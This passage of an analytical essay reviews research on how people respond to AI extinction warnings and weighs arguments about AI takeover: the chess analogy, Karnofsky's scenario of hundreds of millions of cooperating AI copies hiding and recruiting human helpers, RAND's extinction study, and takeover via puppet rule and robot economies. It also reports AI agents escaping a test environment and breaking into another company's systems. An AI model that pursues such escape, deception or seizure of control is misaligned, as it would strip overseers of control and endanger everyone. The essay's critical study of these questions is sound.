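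People do have trouble imagining disasters worse than those they have experienced. Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that people who live on flood plains tended to treat recent floods as the largest they needed to worry about. Human extinction has no precedent, so people may find it even harder to take seriously. But Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers told the public about a remote risk that new organisms might escape, and at first people praised them. Then the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the researchers soon regretted speaking out.

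### Picturing an event without explaining it

Picturing an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, with the causal account adding very little. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine the result of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the result they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

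A second experiment, in which 93 students made predictions about a college football team, had more mixed results. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but imagining it made no difference to how many wins they predicted.

Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that people who imagined a personal event, such as winning a contest or being arrested, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

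If Carroll's result carries over to AI, a film of empty cities might raise people's estimates of extinction risk as much as a careful description of how the cities emptied. However, Carroll's students already knew how a candidate wins an election. Most people don't know how an AI system would kill everyone, and may be unable to picture it until somebody explains.

### Nearer harms and identifiable victims

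People who write about AI risk often advise each other to be concrete, but a message can be concrete in at least three ways. It can concern a nearer harm, such as losing a job. It can describe an identifiable victim, with a name and a family. Or it can give a more detailed route to extinction. Researchers have tested the first two on AI risks, but no published experiment seems to have varied only how detailed the route to extinction is.

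*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence on nearer harms. Several of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation or other organisations that want the public to take AI risk more seriously. In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

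Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth out of six.

Campaigners choosing a slogan should probably pay attention to this result, but it doesn't mean that warnings about extinction have no effect. When people must pick a best and a worst message, some theme has to finish last even if every message moved them. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. All the messages were short, so the test compared topics and couldn't show whether people would respond differently to extinction if they knew how it might happen.

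Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A full account of how everyone dies could make matters worse if people mainly dislike thinking about death, but it might help if the danger feels too abstract. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

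In an experiment on identifiable victims, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of several AI risks, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers kept the stories similar in length and tone, and measured participants' concern about AI before and after reading.

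Every story increased concern, but the stories about individual victims increased it more. Readers found those stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that the vividness accounted for the difference. The most compelling story was about the victim of a chemical weapon designed by an AI system. Unlike the others, it was set in the future and didn't come from a news report, so a story evidently doesn't have to describe a past event to be compelling.

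These researchers recognised that their advice is hard to apply to existential risk, because its victims would number in the billions and none of them has been harmed yet. They also measured concern, which can rise without people thinking the risk more probable. One reader of the study suspected that very specific stories about existential risk backfire, but gave no evidence.

### Putting the reader in the story

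A more extreme way to make a risk concrete is to make the reader the victim. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. The system asks about a person's circumstances, works out how an event would affect them, and suggests phrases as they type. Neither of the paper's two experiments concerned extinction. In one, with 1,007 participants, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

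Both experiments compared using the system to write a personal story with reading an expert's story on the same general subject and with using the system to write about something unrelated. Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Someone with an average response to the personal story would have felt closer to the risk than about 65% of those who read the expert's story.

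The effect on political views was much less consistent. For the satellites, the personal story increased support for protective measures by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. For science funding, the increase was 0.16, and the personal story's effect was not statistically significantly different from that of writing about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising, but they also changed the attitude questions between the experiments, which could explain some of the gap.

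Results were more discouraging in a climate change experiment by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. It assigned American parents to read either a factual report about two possible futures or AI-written letters describing the same futures. The letters were written as if from a stranger in 2050 or from the parent's own child, using the child's real name. Among the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, the letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity. Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

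The letters also made the good future seem less likely, although they described it as vividly as the bad one. This exploratory finding goes against the simple rule that imagining an outcome makes people expect it, and suggests that readers can be moved by a story but still find it too good to be true.

AI extinction may be more like satellite security than climate change, because fewer people have firm political views about it. If so, detailed stories could have a larger effect on what people support. But opinions about AI are becoming more political, which may shrink the effect.

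### Newcomers and people who have heard it before

In the satellite and science-funding experiments, the effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject. A similar pattern appeared in the one before-and-after study of an event about extinction from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026. Soares, now MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

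About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across the two surveys. They chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

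| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts emerged during the event. The newcomers probably heard arguments that were new to them, while the experts had already taken those arguments into account. Careful people would change their estimates this way if the arguments were good, but newcomers are also the least able to spot a bad argument and would move in the same direction if the talk were merely persuasive. Only two experts changed their answers, so the fall in that group could easily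 be due to chance.

The audience was not typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and their median estimate was around 50% even beforehand. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that survey didn't ask them to assume that companies would face little interference. The Harvard study also had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Even with a control group, the study could have measured only the effect of the whole event, and a route to extinction was at most one part of it.

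### Whether detailed stories sound like science fiction

Many people worry that a detailed story about AI killing everyone will remind readers of a film and make them dismiss the whole subject. Trippenbach and colleagues agree, arguing that films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine a loss of control but also make AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. They think readers also find the scenario AI 2027 unrealistic, because people have no intuitive grasp of the exponential growth it describes. Both claims are reasonable, but their message test didn't examine either.

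One of Tversky and Kahneman's results gives the worry some support. A detail that clashes with the rest of a story doesn't make the story more convincing. After reading a description of a man, people thought it less likely that he was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than that either was true alone. For many readers, a swarm of tiny machines may clash in the same way with an otherwise sober account of AI companies. The account would then lose credibility at that point, whether or not the machines are physically possible.

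The most direct evidence about films, from August 2026, points the other way, though it is weak. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which Americans heard messages about AI and used a dial to show their reactions. In the July round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

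For the August round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The researchers reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July became plausible to the participants. Participants brought up science fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but the script had acknowledged that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and the comparison didn't seem to put people off. A film may even help people understand a danger once they have some reason to think it is real.

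Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, spoke to different people, and published neither the number of participants nor the effect size. The incident was also a different kind of evidence from the executives' warnings, because it was something AI agents had actually done. That should change a careful listener's probability more than another paragraph of speculation would. Nobody died in the incident, and the account made an early part of the story believable without describing how AI could go on to kill anyone.

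A detailed fictional catastrophe also seems to have persuaded people in at least one famous case. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing opinion and policy. They argue that it succeeded because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and many viewers remembered the Second World War. That fits the Engagious result, since both audiences could connect an imagined disaster to something that had happened. But the story about an AI-designed chemical weapon was the most compelling in its experiment, even though its victim was fictional too. Chemical weapons have killed people before, so readers may only need to recognise the means of killing.

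### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test the effect of a more detailed route to extinction directly, without much difficulty. They could tell one group only that AI might cause extinction, give a second group a one-sentence route, and give a third a full causal account of the same route. A fourth could read brief descriptions of several routes. To keep the texts equally long, they would have to pad the shorter ones with material about AI that has no bearing on the danger. None of the accounts would need operational detail.

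Participants should estimate the probability of extinction by the described route and, separately, by any means. If the full account raised only the first estimate, it would be drawing attention to one route without making people more worried overall. If people rated the route as more probable than extinction by any means, they would be making the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul. The researchers should also ask what participants would support, because people in the climate experiment felt stronger emotions but did not become more supportive.

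The most useful addition to studies of this question would be a pathway that independent reviewers had rejected, described as vividly as one they had accepted. If both raised readers' estimates of the risk by the same amount, the detail would be persuading readers without helping them tell a sound pathway from a flawed one.

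## The argument that no method need be named

Some people who warn of extinction would leave the pathway out altogether. They think we can predict that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity even though nobody can say how, and they usually explain this with chess. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A much stronger chess player will beat you, even though you can't predict the moves.
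2. A superintelligent AI would stand to humanity as that player stands to you.
3. So if such an AI tried to defeat humanity, it would succeed, and people can predict this without knowing its method.

In Yudkowsky's version, the moves have to remain unknown because if you could predict every move a world champion would make, you could play just as well yourself. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster and argues that the details of the fight are irrelevant. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out similar reasoning without the chess. On this reasoning, a superintelligent AI would be so much better at planning, persuading and spotting patterns that it could probably anticipate any attempt to control it, so people would find it virtually impossible to regain control.

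In an ordinary game of chess, the first premise is very safe. Players have Elo ratings, and someone rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay by an amateur rated about 1100, gives some examples. The amateur's estimated chance of winning is 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200, 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 1 in 1.3 million against the chess program Stockfish.

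### How far a conflict with AI would resemble chess

Chess players know all the rules and can see the whole board. The real world has secrets, inventions and allies who switch sides, and the amateur concedes that these favour the more intelligent side. But fixed rules also help a chess program, because it knows exactly what each move does and can play itself millions of times before it meets an opponent. An AI system couldn't practise defeating humanity in the same way without a very accurate simulation of the world. Critch and Tsimerman assume such a simulation in their story about small groups.

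A chess opponent is also trying to beat you, whereas an AI system might not be. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) summarizes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a conflict. He argued in 2012 that a superintelligent AI would pursue its own goals relentlessly and without regard for human welfare, unless its designers had explicitly given it human values. That may be right, but it is a separate argument that the chess analogy doesn't support.

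Chess players can measure the gap in skill between them from past games. Nobody has played against a superintelligent AI, and we know the gap would be large only because that is what "superintelligent" means. The analogy therefore doesn't show whether anyone will build such a system, or how far ahead of people it would be.

Chess players can't put off the game, either. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that a clever side with few resources would hide, make allies and gather more in secret rather than begin with a fight it was likely to lose. The analogy leaves out this option, so in this respect it understates the AI's chances. It also overstates them, because chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI system would start in a world where people own the power stations, the computers and the armies.

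### Playing without a queen

Chess players have long compensated for large gaps in skill by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, so there are records of how many missing pieces skill can make up for. The amateur tried this against Stockfish. Without its queen, the most powerful piece, Stockfish lost the first game and won only one in ten overall, as the amateur mostly played safely and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before the amateur drew one, and the amateur needed about 30 more games to win one.

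The amateur concluded that far greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. Miles's reasoning would also seem to show that Stockfish, playing without its queen, must beat an amateur, but it didn't.

That result now looks much weaker. Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and its developers hadn't designed it to start a queen down. Other programmers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, for handicap games by playing them against programs that imitate humans. These versions avoid equal trades and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. The table shows some of their results, with draws counted as half a point.

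| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Time per game for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster David Navara, March 2024, before the special training | A few minutes | 3 out of 10 (30%) |
| A knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A few minutes | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two, January 2025 | 3 minutes | 8.5 out of 9 (94%) |
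| A knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5 out of 8 (44%) |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
| A queen, with the human giving up a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes | 14 out of 34 (41%) |
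| A queen | Online players rated above 3000 for one-minute games | 1 minute | 363 out of 446 (81%) |

(Except in the one-minute games, the human usually also gained between one and 30 seconds with every move.)

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), so most of the change between their matches probably came from the new training. Nine months earlier, an extra knight had looked like enough for a strong grandmaster to win a fast match. Someone who estimates from one AI system's failure how large an advantage people need could easily make the same mistake and underestimate the advantage they would need against the next system.

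Bigger handicaps do help. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura then lost by only 9.5–4.5 when Leela started without a rook, even though it was running on a faster computer. Nakamura also drew a match, played at an even faster speed, in which Leela started without a queen. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions on his home computers, so he isn't neutral, but other people can look up the games.

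Time seems to matter at least as much. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) records that Benjamin, rated far below Caruana, won his match with an hour for each game, while Caruana managed a single draw with three minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that when Leela gives up a rook, having 90 minutes instead of three is worth about 600 rating points to a strong human. Even then, nobody in Jerusalem won a game with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92%. If these games are any guide, people with years to respond to a dangerous AI would do much better than people with days, but they would still have to use their advantage almost perfectly.

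A large enough handicap has overcome every skill gap that anyone has tested. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela on about the tenth try when it started without its bishops and knights. The same handicap would be absurdly large if Leela were playing Caruana. Kaufman thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong master but only about 600 to a weaker player, who is more likely to give a piece away. Humanity's armies and power stations might likewise be worth less than they appear if governments don't know how to use them against AI.

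The records probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning get bored and stop, or ask for a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing play on. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a contest open to strong titled players in which only Xiong came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day. People who lose to Leela can study the game and try again, but humanity could not try again after going extinct. An AI system might not get a second chance either, since people who caught it trying to seize power would probably shut it down.

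The first premise therefore needs a qualification. A much stronger player will beat you *unless you start far enough ahead*, and we can't learn from chess how far ahead humanity would be.

### Capability and power

An AI system's capability is its skill, and its power is its ability to change the world around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people who fear superintelligence are too quick to infer power from capability. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats this as central to the disagreement. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that more capable AI will be more powerful, so they focus on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think power depends on what people allow AI to do, so they focus on institutions, incentives and regulation. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's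 work, and according to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

The distinction is easy to miss because some definitions of intelligence include both. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If "superintelligent" means having a vast amount of that ability, a superintelligent AI that wants to defeat humanity will succeed more or less by definition. The second premise then becomes trivial, and the remaining question is whether such a system could exist. If the word only means far better than people at cognitive tasks, people might still be able to stop the system by turning off its electricity.

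Narayanan and Kapoor are surely right that capability doesn't automatically bring power, but people may give AI that power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will quickly overcome many obstacles to AI's use. A company that puts AI in charge of its factories, or an army that puts it in charge of its drones, would be giving it power it lacked.

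### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, tries to show that AI could gain enough power to defeat humanity without being superintelligent or inventing exotic technology. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose that for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for another time.

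Each of his AI systems is about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Their advantage is that there would be so many of them, because training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first one takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers used for training could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

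of running time, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, which would be like adding more than 5% to the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run still more copies.

Karnofsky accepts that people could hinder the AI systems by turning off computers. But he thinks the systems could recruit human helpers to rent property and servers for them, or appear to be working for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. Once they had somewhere safe, they could keep growing until they were strong enough to fight. He doesn't expect a balance of power between different countries' AI systems to protect anyone if the systems side with each other. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have those too and can still break out quickly.

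This argument improves on the chess analogy because readers can check it in parts. For example, if running a copy took a hundred times as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, there would be only about 3 million copies, roughly the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. That many copies is still a lot, but they seem much less like a match for humanity. The assumption that all the copies cooperate matters even more, because without it 300 million copies would not act as a single opponent any more than 300 million people do.

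Karnofsky also gives at least part of a method, a rough causal account of how AI would get money, allies and a safe place to run. He is vaguest about the fighting, which the AI systems might win with huge amounts of military equipment, control of other people's computers, advanced weapons, or some combination. His conclusion is broader than extinction, since it includes AI forcibly containing people, who would still be alive.

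### Asking for a plan that nobody could invent

Dubber and Lazar, researchers at the Australian National University, object that people who write about AI safety, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, mostly describe loss of control in vague terms. They think such work shows that a catastrophe is conceivable but doesn't help anybody decide what to do. They make a similar complaint about recent surveys of AI risk, which don't explain how an AI system with bad aims would cause large-scale damage. In their view, this vagueness suggests that people can wait for clearer signs of danger, unless AI suddenly leaps ahead. They offer their own pathway, which involves military AI systems for cyberattacks and doesn't require superintelligence.

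They are half right about action. Someone who accepts the chess argument has a good reason not to build a superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe, just as someone who can't afford to lose their house shouldn't bet it on a game against Carlsen. But the argument doesn't help an official decide which power stations to protect, because it implies that people will lose whatever they defend.

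People who make the chess argument have a good reply to anyone who wants to know the exact method. Bostrom imagines an AI system that could make better plans than humans can imagine, so asking people to describe its plan means asking them to invent something that, by assumption, they couldn't. Any method they do name will probably be worse than the best one available. If an AI system could reliably pick its best option, then

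P(its attempt succeeds) ≥ P(any method people have named would succeed).

Showing that one named method would fail therefore does not show that the AI would fail. Critics of the research organisation RAND have made much the same point about its attempt to predict what a superintelligence would do.

However, the best available method may still be a bad one. Stockfish was looking for the best moves when it played without its queen and lost to an amateur. Leela later showed that there were much better ways to play without a queen, which supports the reply. But Leela lost to a near-beginner when it played without its bishops and knights, and there may be no way to beat a careful human from that position.

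Even given this reply, a failed search for a method is still evidence. It should make a careful reader less worried, as it should when no pathway passes a strict review, and how much less depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts with a 50% probability that a workable method exists. If people had only a 10% chance of finding such a method if it existed, their failure should lower the reader's probability to 47%. If they had an 80% chance, it should fall to 17%.

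For a superintelligent AI, 10% or less seems plausible, because people would be trying to guess the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. That figure seems less plausible for Karnofsky's AI systems, which are about as clever as human experts. Human experts should be able to think of many of the same plans, so if a group of them looked hard for a way for 300 million remote workers to defeat everyone else and couldn't find one, that should be fairly reassuring.

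### Where a causal account is needed

A causal account doesn't have to predict the AI's moves. Someone watching Leela play chess without a queen may not know its next move, but can see that it has to win back material and needs its opponent to make mistakes. An account of extinction could similarly describe what any successful method would require, such as computers that people can't switch off, without saying how the AI would get them.

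Without such an account, the chess argument still supports a conditional claim. If an AI system were far more capable than people, had resources comparable to theirs and tried to defeat them, people should expect to lose. In that situation, being unable to imagine how it would win would be a poor reason for confidence.

The second premise is the one that needs a causal account, because superintelligence would give an AI system the chess champion's skill but not necessarily resources equal to its opponent's. The account would have to explain how a system that depends on people for electricity and computers becomes powerful enough for its skill to decide the outcome, and why people don't stop it while they still can. To support a claim about extinction, it would also have to explain how everyone dies, since losing a chess game doesn't kill the player.

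## Whether the described methods could kill everyone

In 2025, a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill everyone, though all three doubted that it could. RAND is a research organisation best known for its Cold War studies of how to prevent nuclear catastrophe. The three published their results in May as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist, proposed the project and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

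Their starting hypothesis was that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. One sound scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed ones could prove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. The team doubted that such figures help anybody make policy, so they looked at physical methods instead.

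### RAND's three verdicts

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, though a smaller disaster than the meteor might be enough to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

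The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer thinks a deliberately caused pandemic could in principle kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team couldn't tell whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction but couldn't rule it out.

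Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone even if AI sped it up, since people could move towards the poles. But some gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and the team thought enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. It called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

So a team of sceptics came close to refuting its own hypothesis. Whether it succeeded depends on how much AI has to contribute. The gases would be just as deadly if people released them without AI's help, so the scenario shows that a method may exist, but not that AI would make anyone more likely to succeed with it. Vermeer's summary for general readers was that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible.

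The team also concluded that an AI would fail in all three scenarios unless it had four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team included the objective on this list, even though they had set aside whether an AI would try, because they thought none of the three methods could kill everyone by accident. That may be true of these methods, but not of extinction in general. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about farmland and solar panels, most of the remaining humans starve and nobody intends it.

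Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgment about which risks are worth taking, and research on nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases can't settle it. The study more directly supports his recommendations, which are fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. Most of these would be worth doing even if AI posed no threat.

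### Counting the survivors

Vermeer uses simple arithmetic to show how hard it is to kill everyone. Suppose a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people. The number left alive would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000.

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If that means 4,000, a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave 200 times as many people as needed.

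| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999999% | fewer than one, on average |

Each extra nine in the first column divides the number of survivors by ten, and it takes ten nines to get from 8 billion to less than one. Killing 99.99% of people is only four nines. The remaining six would probably be harder to reach, because the people who are easiest to kill die first. The survivors would include people on remote islands, people with unusual resistance, and people already in hiding.

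Whether the survivors could recover depends on where they are as well as how many there are. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one, who might never meet another. A single community of 5,000 that the disaster missed might do better. RAND's team also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity could survive the attack and die out later. They noted too that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to be as lethal. If a second disaster killed 99.9% of the 800,000, only 800 people would be left.

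Sienicki and Sienicki give a more formal account of why extinction needs its own argument. In their strict sense, humanity is extinct only when no living human remains, so even a population that can no longer have children isn't extinct yet. They separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people come through it. For extinction, this gives

P(extinction through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

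where Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction if the catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that destroys modern civilisation, and that Q is 98%. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.2%. New evidence that AI could bring down civilisation might double the 10%, but the total would still be only 0.4% unless somebody also had a reason to lower Q.

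Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Q means little without a time limit, since surviving the first ten years is different from surviving permanently. With 800,000 survivors, AI would not have caused extinction, but it would still have caused an existential catastrophe if they could never rebuild.

### Taking control first

The month after the RAND report appeared, an existential-risk organisation published a critical reply. Its first objection was that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. People who make the chess argument give the same answer to anyone who demands a plan, and it has the same weakness here.

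The critics' second objection is that people who take power by force seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. They cite the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered to Germany. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. At the same rate, an AI would have to kill about a million people to make the whole world surrender, rather than nearly 8 billion. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The critics added that an AI might not need much force, because it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to do things.

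Some readers of the reply were unconvinced. One said that it would have benefited from a concrete example. Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools for killing everyone, so the critics should obviously have started by naming one that RAND had missed. This reader also accused them of changing the standard for judging RAND's work, because RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could cause extinction and wasn't trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war or loss of control. Someone replied that control does make extinction easier, since whoever rules a population can turn one part of it against another, as past genocides show.

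Both complaints about the critics seem fair, but the second matters less because control would help an AI meet RAND's own requirements. An AI that already ruled the world would have the physical systems it needed, wouldn't have to hide, and could have people build robots to replace its human maintainers. It could also spend decades searching for isolated communities. The critics' route therefore fits RAND's list quite well, with the AI meeting most of the requirements before the killing begins. RAND's team mostly studied an AI that tries to kill everyone while people still run the world.

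The Rotterdam example supports less than the critics wanted. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and that army did more to make the threat effective than the small number of deaths did. An AI would need something equivalent. The occupation also ended after five years, because Germany's enemies were still fighting elsewhere. An AI that controlled one country would have the same problem, and to keep control permanently it would have to defeat every power that might come to that country's rescue.

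RAND gives good reasons to doubt that an AI could wipe out humanity in a single attack with familiar weapons, at least nuclear ones. The critics are right that these reasons barely apply to an AI that takes control first. But they haven't shown how an AI would take control, or why it would then kill people who no longer threatened it. RAND's study didn't cover a permanent takeover that people survive.

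### Keeping the power on

The fourth of RAND's requirements may be the hardest to meet at present. AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people provide all of these. RAND's team thought that if enough people died in a pandemic, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, stopping the AI before it could reach the survivors. RAND has also considered a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. That would partly meet the requirement, but somebody or something would still have to repair the power stations.

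Even an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed would have to keep running until the last survivors were dead, unless its first attack killed everyone.

A forum essay describes how an AI might meet the requirement without being superintelligent or inventing exotic technology. It would first take over one country, ruling through human puppets so that nobody noticed. Robots would then build more robots until they could do everything people do for the AI, and the AI would wait until then to try to kill everyone. The author guesses that this buildup would take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He or she thinks the AI would be most vulnerable during that year, because other countries might notice and attack.

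Readers disagreed about how complete the robot economy would have to be. One reader thought that a single robot with a roomful of equipment and some solar panels could salvage enough from the ruins to start rebuilding. Others replied that modern supply chains are extremely complex, and that robots made from old car parts would get less reliable with each generation. A lot depends on how many advanced chips each robot needs. If it needs thousands, salvaged chips would soon run out, but if it needs only a few, the robots might have decades to learn to make more, perhaps by slow, simple methods that human companies reject as too expensive. Nobody in the discussion had good figures for any of this.

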